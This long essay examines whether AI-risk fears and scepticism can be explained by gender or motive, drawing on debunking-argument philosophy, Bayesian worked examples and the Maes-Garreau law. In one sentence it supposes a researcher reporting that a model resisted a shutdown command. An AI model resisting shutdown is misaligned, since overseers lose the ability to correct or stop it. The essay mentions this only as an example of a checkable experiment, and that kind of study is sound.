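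The parodies have limits. The one about Einstein depends on a pun, whereas Chiang's comparison depends on a similarity in how two things work, which Alexander himself calls real. Physicists also have ample independent evidence for black holes, so a story about Einstein's psychology cannot undermine belief in them. A story about Musk's psychology might still explain why he holds a belief with much less support. Alexander anticipates this objection. Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, and awful things go on in Hollywood, yet nobody concludes that the warming is a projection of the celebrities' guilt. If this example seems sillier than Chiang's, he says, that is only because we are already convinced about the climate. He is right, so readers who want to know how much weight to give Chiang's diagnosis have to look at the case about AI first.

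Alexander also argues that Chiang has the history wrong. The theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Here Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that the theory can be explained by its origins, and disputes only Chiang's account of them. This works against Chiang, but it would not work against a gendered version of his thesis, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Hawking are all men.

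### Was Chiang refuting anything?

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One commenter, komponisto, argued that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. On this reading, Chiang claimed that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous. That claim could count against the danger from AI only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another commenter, danielsodash, read Chiang as neutral about AI, or perhaps complacent, and proposed worrying about both AI and capitalism. A third, yodelyak, argued that the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI are amoral ones that put money first, so a campaign to make them less single-minded is already work on AI risk.

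The commenters' reading fits most of the essay. Chiang ends by asking companies to behave better than the AIs they fear, and he says he is far more concerned about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about an AI "waking up". He also finds it ironic that people discuss how to align a superintelligence with human goals when nobody has aligned Facebook with the public good. He is complaining that other risks are neglected and that the proposed remedies are skewed, and neither complaint depends on a theory of projection. But the reading does not fit the passage on what the fears "reflect", where Chiang does suggest that the technologists' character explains their belief.

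Alexander told a commenter called Sniffnoy that he would answer an object-level argument (one about AI itself) if Chiang ever made one. Sniffnoy then quoted Chiang's sentence about the genie and the mathematician. Another reader complained that Alexander kept restating Chiang's view as something silly and refuting that version, so that anyone new to the subject still had to take the danger on trust. The complaint is reasonable, because showing that Chiang's diagnosis fails to refute AI risk does not show that the risk is real. Alexander left that case to an FAQ he had written elsewhere.

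The mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires both writers, sided with Alexander. In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, Häggström (2018) summarises Chiang as arguing that only capitalism is a real danger, because capitalism exists and superintelligence does not. He calls this a non sequitur, and the argument as he summarises it is one, since people can have good reason to fear something that nobody has built yet.

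Chiang later made the argument that was missing from his earlier essay. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he examined the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion and found it less plausible the more he scrutinised them. He also told Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. The argument in the New Yorker article does not depend on that remark.

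### A parody for *Feminist Theory*

In 2017 and 2018 Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose, three critics of what they called "grievance studies", wrote twenty hoax papers and sent them to academic journals, mostly in gender studies. They wanted to show that these fields put politics ahead of truth. One of the papers, *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, parodied the gendered critique of AI risk. They submitted it to *Feminist Theory* under the name of an invented scholar, Stephanie Moore.

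The paper borrows the phrase "masculine imaginary" from the philosopher Luce Irigaray and uses it for a linear, logical way of thinking that supposedly silences women. "Moore" claims that AI safety researchers are trapped in this way of thinking. They speak of a "control problem", and she treats their wish for control as the same drive that subordinated women and colonised peoples. She argues that a machine built by such men will learn to dominate, and that white men see in it the treatment they have given others, "and they are afraid". In the last part she compares the machine to Frankenstein's creature, which turned violent because nobody showed it sympathy. The hoaxers also quote Pinker's alpha-male remark as a concession from an opponent.

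The hoaxers' jargon contains a claim that somebody could investigate. They cite a genuine 2017 paper from *Science*, which found that software trained on ordinary text picks up human stereotypes. Whether such software would also learn to seek domination is a question about machines, and anyone's fear is irrelevant to the answer.

Boghossian and colleagues list the paper as awaiting a decision after the first round of review, not as accepted. In the letter they reproduce, the journal tells "Dr. Moore" that two experts found it a strong piece and suggested minor revisions. The only comment attached is a request that she shorten it and follow the journal's requirements.

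If the letter is complete, two reviewers at one journal did not object in writing to a sweeping claim about white men's motives, which the paper supports with literary theory and a hostile reading of one researcher's prose. That is a fair reason to think poorly of the review, but not to think that gender studies is worse than other fields. Alison Phipps, a professor of gender studies at the University of Sussex, pointed out in Times Higher Education that the hoaxers targeted only fields they disliked and had no control group. Social scientists had been testing journals with deceptive submissions since at least 1975, and most had used a control group. The hoaxers could have sent out the same paper with capitalism in place of patriarchy, or sent an equally thin paper that flattered engineers to a computer science journal. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the reviewers were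 lenient because of the paper's politics or because unpaid reviewers with heavy workloads are often lenient.

Phipps also reports that the editors of one targeted journal, which she does not name, dispute the status the hoaxers gave their paper. Lagerspetz (2020), in *“The Grievance Studies Affair” Project*, concludes that the experiment failed to provide the evidence the hoaxers sought. They followed reviewers' advice closely and learned fairly quickly how to write an acceptable article, so their hoaxes gradually became harder to distinguish from serious papers.

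That line is especially hard to find in this case. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, compared several of the other hoax papers with their authors' later descriptions and found that the descriptions were exaggerated. In interviews, the authors described one paper as a proposal to train men like dogs, with electric collars, although the text calls the training "purely metaphorical". Cole attributes this to faulty memory, not deceit. The summary of the Frankenstein paper is also misleading. It describes the paper as arguing that AI should be given control over humanity, but in the text "Moore" attacks a proposal to let a friendly superintelligence govern the world and asks for empathy instead of an instrument of control.

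Two years later, Cave made the same argument more carefully under his own name and supported it with a history of intelligence testing. Dismissing his version because three hoaxers had written something similar would again be the genetic fallacy.

### Trauma and the year 2028

People who take the risk seriously also psychologize one another. Many of them discuss it on LessWrong, an online forum where a longtime member who posts as Valentine suggested in June 2025 that trauma might lie behind much of the despair. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) asks readers to suppose that many very clever people carry pain from before they could speak, such as the pain of an infant whom nobody held. They cannot see it as pain because it affects how the whole world looks to them. In Valentine's account, the infant can only cry, and does so by making the world seem horrifying. When such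 people gather and agree that everything is doomed, it feels a little like being heard, but the infant cries louder because nobody has comforted it.

Valentine grants that there is a real concern about AI and that the trauma story may be wrong, and tells readers who are sure of their case to ignore the story as a distraction that is hard to falsify. Valentine also proposes that the forum stop and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025, with doom always seeming imminent.

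One commenter wrote that the trauma theory was "too much like Bulverism for my taste". Valentine denied the charge, saying the plan was to name in advance some signs that would show whether the theory was roughly right or wrong, and then check for them. Another commenter set out the fallacy step by step and added two objections. The first was that people outside LessWrong also expect a catastrophe, and their arguments don't become wrong because traumatised people agree with them. The second was that the theory implies forum members are in no position to judge their own arguments, which the commenter thought was close to gaslighting.

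In the same discussion, Valentine put the probability that AI risk is all projection at "nonzero, but close to zero". The remaining claim is that strong feelings make it harder to see what is true. This isn't Bulverism, because it is only a reason for more caution and doesn't assume an error.

The proposed check is less convincing than the caveats. A commenter objected that most people with fairly short forecasts expected the critical period between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not surprise them. Checking at a later date would not help much either, because it would test the forecasts, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the forecasters' infancies. Testing the trauma theory would require finding out whether people who expect doom had worse infancies than people who don't.

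The dispute is not about gender, even though Valentine's example of early pain is "Mommy wouldn't hold me".

### Why the others don't worry

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has applied psychologizing to people who doubt AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the causes of their doubt. Some sceptics have no training in the field, and others are experts in the wrong part of it, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. Some have never read the literature or have met only weak versions of the argument. Others are professional sceptics. Many have money, reputations and stock options that depend on AI, and Yampolskiy compares their companies to tobacco firms that told the public cigarettes were safe.

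He describes the sceptics as very smart and ethical people, and later in the paper he answers their objections, which is more than Mrs Bulver does. But he explains why they are sceptical before he answers them, and he uses stronger terms than his evidence supports. He defines "AI risk denial" by analogy with climate denial, as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. Elsewhere in the paper, that consensus is the view of "the AI Safety community", whose members mostly joined because they were worried. He concedes that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future superintelligence, since the evidence there is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

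In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", which assumes that the dangers are unrealistic. He suggests that some companies want governments to burden their competitors with rules, and that some founders want investors to think anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that alarm wins attention and lets people "play savior", which resembles Rudra's superhero, though Ng makes no remarks about men. He also suggests that people who have won praise for a mild warning may go on to stronger ones and then feel they have to stay consistent.

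Ng then says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he usually sticks to the issues when he argues about policy. Sticking to the issues is good advice, but he doesn't follow it in most of the letter. He also declares his loyalties to the AI community and to open-source software.

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, four philosophers and students at Boston University, argued that critics of AI have incentives too. Language models threaten the income and status of writers, artists and academics, they wrote, so these groups use whatever argument is available. Opposing AI also signals loyalty to one's friends. Among the claims they dispute are Chiang's about the unreliability of chatbots and Crawford's about their environmental impact. Chiang and Crawford had themselves looked for the sources of other people's fears, as the essay does with theirs.

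Kumar and colleagues attribute motivated reasoning to critics, but they write that doing so "doesn't refute these arguments", and they devote most of their essay to the arguments themselves. For instance, they respond to the charge that using chatbots harms the climate by estimating that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes. A reader can check those figures without judging the critics' motives. They are responding to critics of present-day language models, not critics of AI risk arguments, and they themselves list human extinction among the worries that deserve to be taken more seriously.

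None of these three explanations is about gender, though it would be easy to produce a gendered explanation of either the sceptics or the cautious. A supporter of faster AI development could dismiss caution as motherly fussing or unmanly timidity. The insults from sceptics that Yampolskiy collects include "technophobic", "paranoid" and "AI weenies". The last comes from Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who defends judging an idea partly by its believers. Calling someone a weenie mocks them as feeble or timid, and so as lacking manliness, but it is not an argument that caution is feminine and therefore mistaken. Anyone who made that argument would be answering a claim about machines with a remark about sex, as Mrs Bulver answered a claim about a triangle.

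### One test for both sides

All these diagnoses of motive could be correct at once. Executives may exaggerate for investors, researchers may play down dangers for the sake of their stock options, and writers may resent the competition. So the fact that everybody makes such diagnoses does not show that the practice is wrong. If they are all correct, readers have reason to trust everyone's word somewhat less and to look more at the arguments.

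To be consistent, a critic must apply the same test to both sides. Rudra asked who might profit from exaggerating the danger, but not whether the two executives she cited as sceptics might profit from denying it. The results may differ, since a former employee who gave up shares to issue a warning has a different interest from a chief executive who is raising funds.

Some explanations fail even when critics apply them evenly, because the same motive can explain opposite beliefs. Ng thinks money makes people in the industry raise the alarm, and Yampolskiy thinks it keeps them quiet. Both are plausible, so we cannot infer from someone's shares in an AI company alone which way their judgement leans.

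Pride in one's intelligence can also explain both belief and disbelief in AI risk, which is a problem for Cave's account of why affluent white men fear superior machines. Cave attributes belief in the danger to wounded pride. But Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who argues that superintelligence could threaten people's sense of self-worth and so give some of them a reason to reject the evidence for it. Masculinity can explain opposite reactions at least as easily. A man attached to an ideal of mastery might dread a rival, or he might refuse to admit that anything frightens him. Unless a critic says in advance which reaction to expect, and from whom, the ideal of mastery explains the worried and the unworried equally well, so it is not evidence against either.

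## When does the origin of a belief bear on whether it is true?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him because going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

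*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts from Cohen's case and from the casual accusation that you only believe something because you are a liberal, a Christian or a woman. Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it does not bear on whether the belief is true. Every belief has some irrelevant influences behind it, so if they all counted against the beliefs they affected, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything. But some must count, because otherwise a person could ignore the discovery that she had been brainwashed. So a gendered critic who finds an irrelevant influence on the fear of AI has not yet found a reason to doubt that fear. The critic needs a debunking argument showing that the influence made error likely.

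### What a debunking argument has to show

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the standard form of a debunking argument. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the person is not justified in holding the belief. The simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A more realistic one is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much.

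Gendered critics can easily defend the epistemic premise, since few people would argue that a wish to play superhero tracks the truth about machines. The causal premise is harder to establish. An off-track factor somewhere in the history of the belief is not enough, because the off-track process must leave no room for one that does track the truth. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, yet this does nothing to discredit the theory. Similarly, a critic who shows only that a boyhood spent on science fiction led a man into computing has not debunked his belief, because he may have met the argument about instrumental convergence there and judged it on its merits.

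Kahane also considers the speculation that Karl Marx's ideas on alienation came from an agonizing skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease produced the belief, it may have driven Marx to look for good reasons, and he may have kept the belief because of them. This would be post hoc justification, as opposed to post hoc rationalization, in which a motive that doesn't track the truth also shapes the reasons. A critic who thinks that a taste for domination first made Musk afraid of AI would therefore have to show that it also explains what he has read and concluded since. Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences propose a surprising hypothesis about the source of a view, then treat the hypothesis as firmly established, and then treat the view as discredited. Kielos-Marçal's step from Musk's remarks to a patriarchal imagination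 is an example.

Debunking does more damage to a belief that rests on intuition alone, because it can leave the belief with no support. Kahane is writing about ethics, but forecasts about AI have a similar weakness. No accepted calculation yields Hinton's figure of 10% to 20%. He presumably weighed many things he knows and settled on a range that seemed right, so a critic who could show that temperament determined the range would have removed most of its support. The thesis of instrumental convergence is less vulnerable because its proponents give reasons that other people can examine.

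Even a successful debunking argument is, in Kahane's phrase, "purely negative": the claim may still be true.

### Possible error and probable error

Vavova uses an example to consider when believers themselves should doubt a belief because of its origin. A volunteer in a laboratory watches a short video and reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. Convinced that the therapy works, she goes home with a puppy for her grandmother. The experimenters then email her to say that, for half of the volunteers, the video contained subliminal cues that primed them to find the data compelling. They cannot disclose which half she was in.

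It would be absurd for her to reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she was therefore lucky enough to escape the priming. Yet the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar reply. He thought people whose upbringing happened to incline them towards what their evidence supports could simply count themselves lucky. Vavova objects that this would let them ignore even the most damning evidence of their own unreliability.

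Her own rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Under this rule, the volunteer should revise the belief, but the experimenter need not. The email made the volunteer's error probable, whereas it is merely possible that somebody primed the experimenter too, just as it is possible that she is a brain in a vat.

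Vavova rejects a stricter rule, on which people would have to give up any belief unless they had independent reason to think themselves reliable. That rule leads to general scepticism, because it also applies to every belief that people might use to show they are reliable. So a critic has to give a man who fears AI a reason to think that his masculinity has impaired his judgement, rather than expect him to prove that it hasn't.

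Suppose someone belongs to a circle where nearly everyone expects disaster from AI, and he knows of another circle, equally clever and well informed, where hardly anyone does. Setting aside the arguments about AI, he would have trusted either circle to get such a question right. He is then in Cohen's position, and under Vavova's rule both he and the members of the other circle should become less confident. To stay as confident as he was, he needs a reason independent of the dispute to think the other circle is more likely to be mistaken. Vavova gives an example in an invented variation on Cohen's case, where Harvard's W. V. Quine is charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer is dull, so Cohen can reasonably suppose that charisma swayed the Harvard students.

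Roger White doubts that the origin of a belief is what should trouble us in such cases. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with an example in which the cause of a belief is also a reason for it. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. He holds that a cause that is not a reason threatens a belief only through something else, such as disagreement. On this view, what should bother Cohen is that able philosophers at Harvard think he is wrong. Applied to AI, White's view would mean that a man's sex gives him no reason to doubt his fears, though he might have a reason if equally informed women are not afraid. Vavova answers that a belief's origin can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same belief, anyone who found out would still have grounds for doubt.

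Another response is that the same evidence can permit more than one rational conclusion, as when jurors disagree about a hard case. Two people who put the risk from AI at 1% and 20% might then both be rational, and neither would need to care what they would have thought among different people. Vavova replies that bias or wishful thinking can still make people violate their own standards, and that learning of such an influence is evidence that they have done so.

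### An alarm in numbers

New information can undercut a belief by removing a reason for it, or rebut it by giving a reason to think it false. In one of Vavova's examples, a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that the capital of Maine is Portland, so she loses her reason for believing it. If she reads in an old atlas that the capital is Augusta, she gains a reason to think it is not Portland. The arguments Kahane describes undercut beliefs.

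A listener gives some risk a probability of 0.2. Experts then raise an alarm, which she thinks they would do with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.3 if it is not. In a thousand situations like hers, the risk would be real in 200, and the experts would raise the alarm in 180 of those. They would also raise it in 240 of the other 800. Of these 420 alarms, 180, or about 43%, concern a real risk, so the alarm raises her probability from 0.2 to about 0.43.

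Now she learns that the experts want glory, and that this motive would make them raise the alarm with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is real. They raise it in 180 of the 200 situations where the risk is real and in 720 of the 800 where it is not. The risk is therefore real in 180 of 900 alarms, so her probability that it is real returns to 0.2. Given the motive, the alarm is no longer evidence for the risk, but she has no reason to go below 0.2. A critic who infers from the motive that the risk is not real has mistaken a loss of evidence for the risk for evidence against it.

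Critics are seldom certain of anyone's motives. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the motive is at work, the probability of an alarm without a real risk is 0.6, halfway between 0.3 without the motive and 0.9 with it. Her probability that the risk is real is then about 0.27. Biographical hints about the experts should therefore make their testimony weaker evidence, but not worthless.

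| What the listener thinks of the experts | Chance of an alarm if the risk is real | Chance of an alarm if it is not | Her probability after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distorting motive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| An even chance of a distorting motive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Certainly a distorting motive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| False dangers excite them more than real ones | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

To get below 0.2, she needs evidence that is more likely if the risk is not real than if it is. A failed prediction could provide it, and so could silence from experts without the motive. Suppose a separate group of such experts has examined the matter and said nothing, and that they would have spoken up with the original probabilities of 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.3 if it is not. They stay silent in 20 of the 200 situations where the risk is real and in 560 of the 800 where it is not, so her probability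 that the risk is real falls to 20/580, or about 0.03.

The original alarm could lower her figure if the experts were anti-reliable, meaning more likely to raise an alarm when there is no danger than when there is one, as in the last row of the table. A critic who claims this would have to explain why wanting to be heroes would have that effect on men.

The critics' case is stronger if the listener's starting figure of 0.2 already reflects the influence of the experts now under suspicion. Many people's opinions about superintelligence come partly from those experts. If an earlier alarm of the same kind had raised her from about 0.08 to 0.2, then discovering the motive cancels that alarm too, and she should return to 0.08. This is still undercutting, because she is only going back to what she would have thought if she had never heard from these experts.

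Klement's account of sound genetic reasoning explains why critics may bring up motives. Someone who argues that AI must be dangerous because so many experts fear it is already reasoning from the origin of a belief. They assume the best explanation for the experts' belief is that the experts have seen good evidence, and conclude that the belief is probably true. Klement thinks arguments of this form can be sound, but a critic can respond with a better explanation of the same belief, and may cite the believer's culture, race or historical situation without committing a fallacy.

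He compares this to a man in a business suit walking into a convenience store. We expect the man to buy something until we notice that he is wearing a ski mask and brandishing a pistol. But to defeat the argument from expert belief, the critic's explanation has to be at least as good as the one it replaces.

### Arguments and the people who choose them

When experts also give their reasons, the audience doesn't have to rely only on their word. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, as Fallacy Files notes, but his dishonesty doesn't affect whether his argument is valid.

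Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that makes the pavement slippery and runs for a tenth of the night. If you know only that it is night, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the probability is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, because the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Probability theorists say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

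Yudkowsky thinks that arguments screen off the authority of experts. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and these lead experts to believe it. Someone who has not seen the arguments can infer from the experts' belief that good ones probably exist, but once they fully understand the arguments, they have very little left to learn from the fact that experts accept them.

He concedes that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A better expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. A reader who cannot follow a technical argument at all has to rely on what she knows about the speaker. But many readers can follow the paper-clip story well enough to judge it for themselves, which they cannot do with Hinton's percentage.

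A motive can still bias the choice of which arguments to present. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and various signs that are uncertain evidence of which. The owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that the higher bidder's box holds the diamond, then fills the space above with signs in its favour. A curious inquirer studies all the signs before writing down a probability. The two pages may look alike, but only the inquirer's conclusion would have changed if the signs had been different. The arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence only of which owner paid more.

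In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the arguer may say only true things but need not say everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have one. Unless the buyer can look at the box and add up all the signs herself, she must allow for whatever he left out.

The author of an argument is irrelevant only if the argument leaves out nothing important. A valid proof meets this condition, because adding a premise can never make a valid deduction invalid, but a case that rests on many separate considerations may not. Suppose a man who longs to be a hero has collected twelve considerations in favour of doom and ignored nine against it. Even if all twelve are sound, checking them one at a time will not reveal the omission. His motive is a reason to look for considerations he left out.

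Even a hired arguer's case is some evidence for the claim. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing case is usually somewhat more likely if the claim is true. dkl9 adds that people who regularly find cases for false claims convincing are being convinced by the wrong things.

In his essays on the LessWrong forum, Yudkowsky holds that a conclusion is only as good as the process that produced it. Gendered critics can use this premise, which many of their opponents already accept. A critic who says that believers in AI doom would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence is making a claim about that process. A defender who accepts Yudkowsky's premise cannot dismiss the claim as the genetic fallacy. He has to dispute the facts and argue that these people did examine the evidence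 before reaching their conclusion.

Yudkowsky meant the parable mainly as a caution about one's own thinking. In the discussion of *The Bottom Line*, a commenter warns that anyone whose job is to argue cleverly will find it convenient to accuse opponents of only arguing cleverly. The commenter still thinks it important to find out whether a clever arguer or a curious inquirer is trying to convince you, because the inquirer's conclusion is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

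### Cegłowski's outside view

Maciej Cegłowski argues that the character of an argument's believers can count against it even when the listener can find no flaw in it. He made this case in *Superintelligence* (2016), a web conference talk that he published on his site, Idle Words. In his example, people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. You question them for an hour, and they completely persuade you. Taking the inside view means judging their arguments on the merits, while taking the outside view means ignoring what they say and looking at the form and context. They wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they belong to a cult.

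Cegłowski's critique is not Bulverism, because he argues on the merits first. He offers eleven objections, most of which use a joke to make a serious point. Stephen Hawking could not talk an unwilling cat into its carrier, so a huge advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control. Cegłowski's roommate, the smartest person he ever met, lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft, so an intelligent agent need not want to improve itself or conquer the galaxy. The roommate example is relevant to instrumental convergence regardless of who raises it.

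Many of the outside arguments are about the kind of person that believing in AI risk turns you into, such as a megalomaniac or one of the "rich dudes who think they are Batman". These are supposed effects of the belief, but a debunking argument has to be about its causes. Fear of AI might make men grandiose without being caused by grandiosity, and true beliefs can also have bad effects on people.

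Cegłowski comes closer to identifying a cause of the belief when he compares believers to nine-year-olds with flashlights in a tent who mistake their own shadows for a monster. Alexander's warning about hunting for resemblances applies to this comparison, to the image of the devil that Chiang published a year later, and to Kielos-Marçal's 2024 image of a screaming patriarchy.

Gender comes up most directly in a quotation from Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who worried that a "predominantly male gang of kids, mostly white" was building the core of AI. But his complaint was that many of these young men expect machines to sort out politics and society for us, a hope that does little to explain a fear of AI.

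The best of the outside arguments is about the listener's credulity. When Cegłowski lived in Vermont, he used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies and become convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. This taught him that he is very easy to persuade. He also cites an essay by Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and believed each in turn, until he noticed that they contradicted one another. If an hour with brilliant talkers would convince someone like this whether or not they were right, then his conviction is no evidence that they are. Alexander defends AI risk arguments, so this is another premise that critics can borrow from their opponents.

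A defender can reply that this caution only returns the listener to what she believed before the visitors told her about the UFO. To show that the UFO probably isn't coming, a critic needs the record of similar groups, and that record depends heavily on which groups count as similar. Cegłowski's own talk opens with a case that doesn't fit the pattern. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. To an outsider this must have sounded as mad as anything in Bostrom, yet Cegłowski calls it a legitimate concern. Physicists at Los Alamos settled it by taking the inside view and analysing whether a reaction between nitrogen nuclei could sustain itself, and nobody had to consider what sort of people the physicists were.

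He says they could trust their analysis because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas our understanding of minds is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. That is a good reason to distrust confident arguments about superintelligence, but it is an equally good reason to distrust confident reassurance.

Someone who takes the outside view judges an idea by who holds it, so their judgment can change when the believers do. In 2016 Cegłowski could portray the believers largely as investors, billionaires and self-professed rationalists. Hinton has since left Google and joined them. Someone taking the outside view should therefore find the idea more respectable now than in 2016, although the argument in Bostrom's book is the same.

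### What rests on testimony

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) begins from the fact that people get most of their beliefs from the word of others. Much of the public case about AI risk reaches people this way, and those are the parts that an explanation of the speakers' motives can weaken.

A signed statement that gives no reasons is pure testimony, so its weight depends on whether the signatories would have signed it whether or not it was true. Having many signatories helps less than it seems to. In the example above, a second alarm from equally reliable experts who had reached their view independently would raise the listener's probability from 0.43 to about 0.69. If the second group had trusted the first, her probability would stay at 0.43. Hundreds of signatures from people who read the same books and go to the same parties fall somewhere in between.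 Kahane quotes a similar point from the philosopher Derek Parfit about attitudes that evolution explains. If we would all have an attitude even if it were not justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified.

Experts are under somewhat less pressure to conform in anonymous surveys, but the results still depend on who becomes an expert. Kahane illustrates this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you whatever experiences you liked. Philosophers overwhelmingly regard it as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, and few of those become professional philosophers, so the consensus may partly reflect who stayed. Similarly, people who find AI risk arguments silly are unlikely to become AI safety researchers, so a survey of that field would probably find more alarm than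 the evidence alone would produce. A survey of everyone who works on machine learning could err in the other direction, because people who think the work might kill everyone have some reason to do something else.

Individual estimates such as Hinton's and much of what employees say about their companies' unreleased systems are also testimony. An outsider may have no other evidence about those systems.

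Other parts of the case can be checked directly. Readers can assess the thesis of instrumental convergence, or ask whether each improvement in an AI would make the next one easier or harder, without knowing anything about Bostrom's life. Experiments on existing systems allow a further check. If a researcher reports that a model resisted a shutdown command, others with access to the model can rerun the test. Her motives may have led her to publish that test and leave out nine others in which the model complied, as the clever arguer left out inconvenient signs. Someone with different motives can correct for this by running those tests too.

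Most newspaper readers cannot rerun such an experiment, so even a report of its results is testimony to them. Evidence that the researcher craves attention may therefore give them good reason to be less confident, while a specialist who has repeated the experiment can ignore that evidence.

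## Can explanations by gender or desire be tested?

The claim that men fear superintelligence because they are attached to an ideal of mastery is causal, and researchers can test it like any other causal claim. If it is true, people strongly attached to that ideal should be more afraid than people who aren't. A list of frightened men can't establish this, because it leaves out men who hold the ideal and feel no fear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Both are men, so their sex can't explain their disagreement.

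The difference in fear also has to remain after researchers account for other causes. The same survey found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have read the arguments for AI risk, and that half of the people who have read them worry, compared with a tenth of those who haven't. Then 34 of the men and 18 of the women would worry, even though a man and a woman who had read the same things would be equally likely to worry.

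The critic could reply that the ideal of mastery led the men to read about AI risk in the first place. It may have, but that would not by itself discredit what they came to believe, just as Einstein's physics would not be discredited if he had taken it up because he lacked musical talent.

A good explanation should also predict something new, because explanations for known facts are easy to invent. Cave's account could do this. If affluent white men fear AI because their position rests on their supposed intelligence, reading about a machine that outthinks people should frighten them more than reading about one that is merely stronger. The difference should be smaller among people who take less pride in their intelligence. A psychologist could test this by randomly assigning readers one of the two descriptions and asking how much they fear AI.

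### Forecasters and their own deaths

One explanation by desire has already been tested this way, although it concerns hope rather than fear. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive in the last years when they could still benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. If the law holds, a forecaster who hopes that AI will defeat death would expect this to happen shortly before he would otherwise die.

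The original evidence for the Maes-Garreau law is an anecdote. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Kelly, who was repeating the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In Brooks's account, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that human minds would be copied into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. The years matched in every case. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

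In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a larger collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had found 257 predictions about AI in the literature since the 1950s, and 95 of these gave a date for a machine about as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate the year the forecaster would die, and they compared it with the predicted year. If the law were exactly right, the two years would be the same.

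Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. By chance, about 17% would have fallen in that window if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each expected death. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence does not support the law. Both worked at institutes that took AI risk seriously, and a reader may suspect that they welcomed this result, but they published the data so that others could repeat the calculation.

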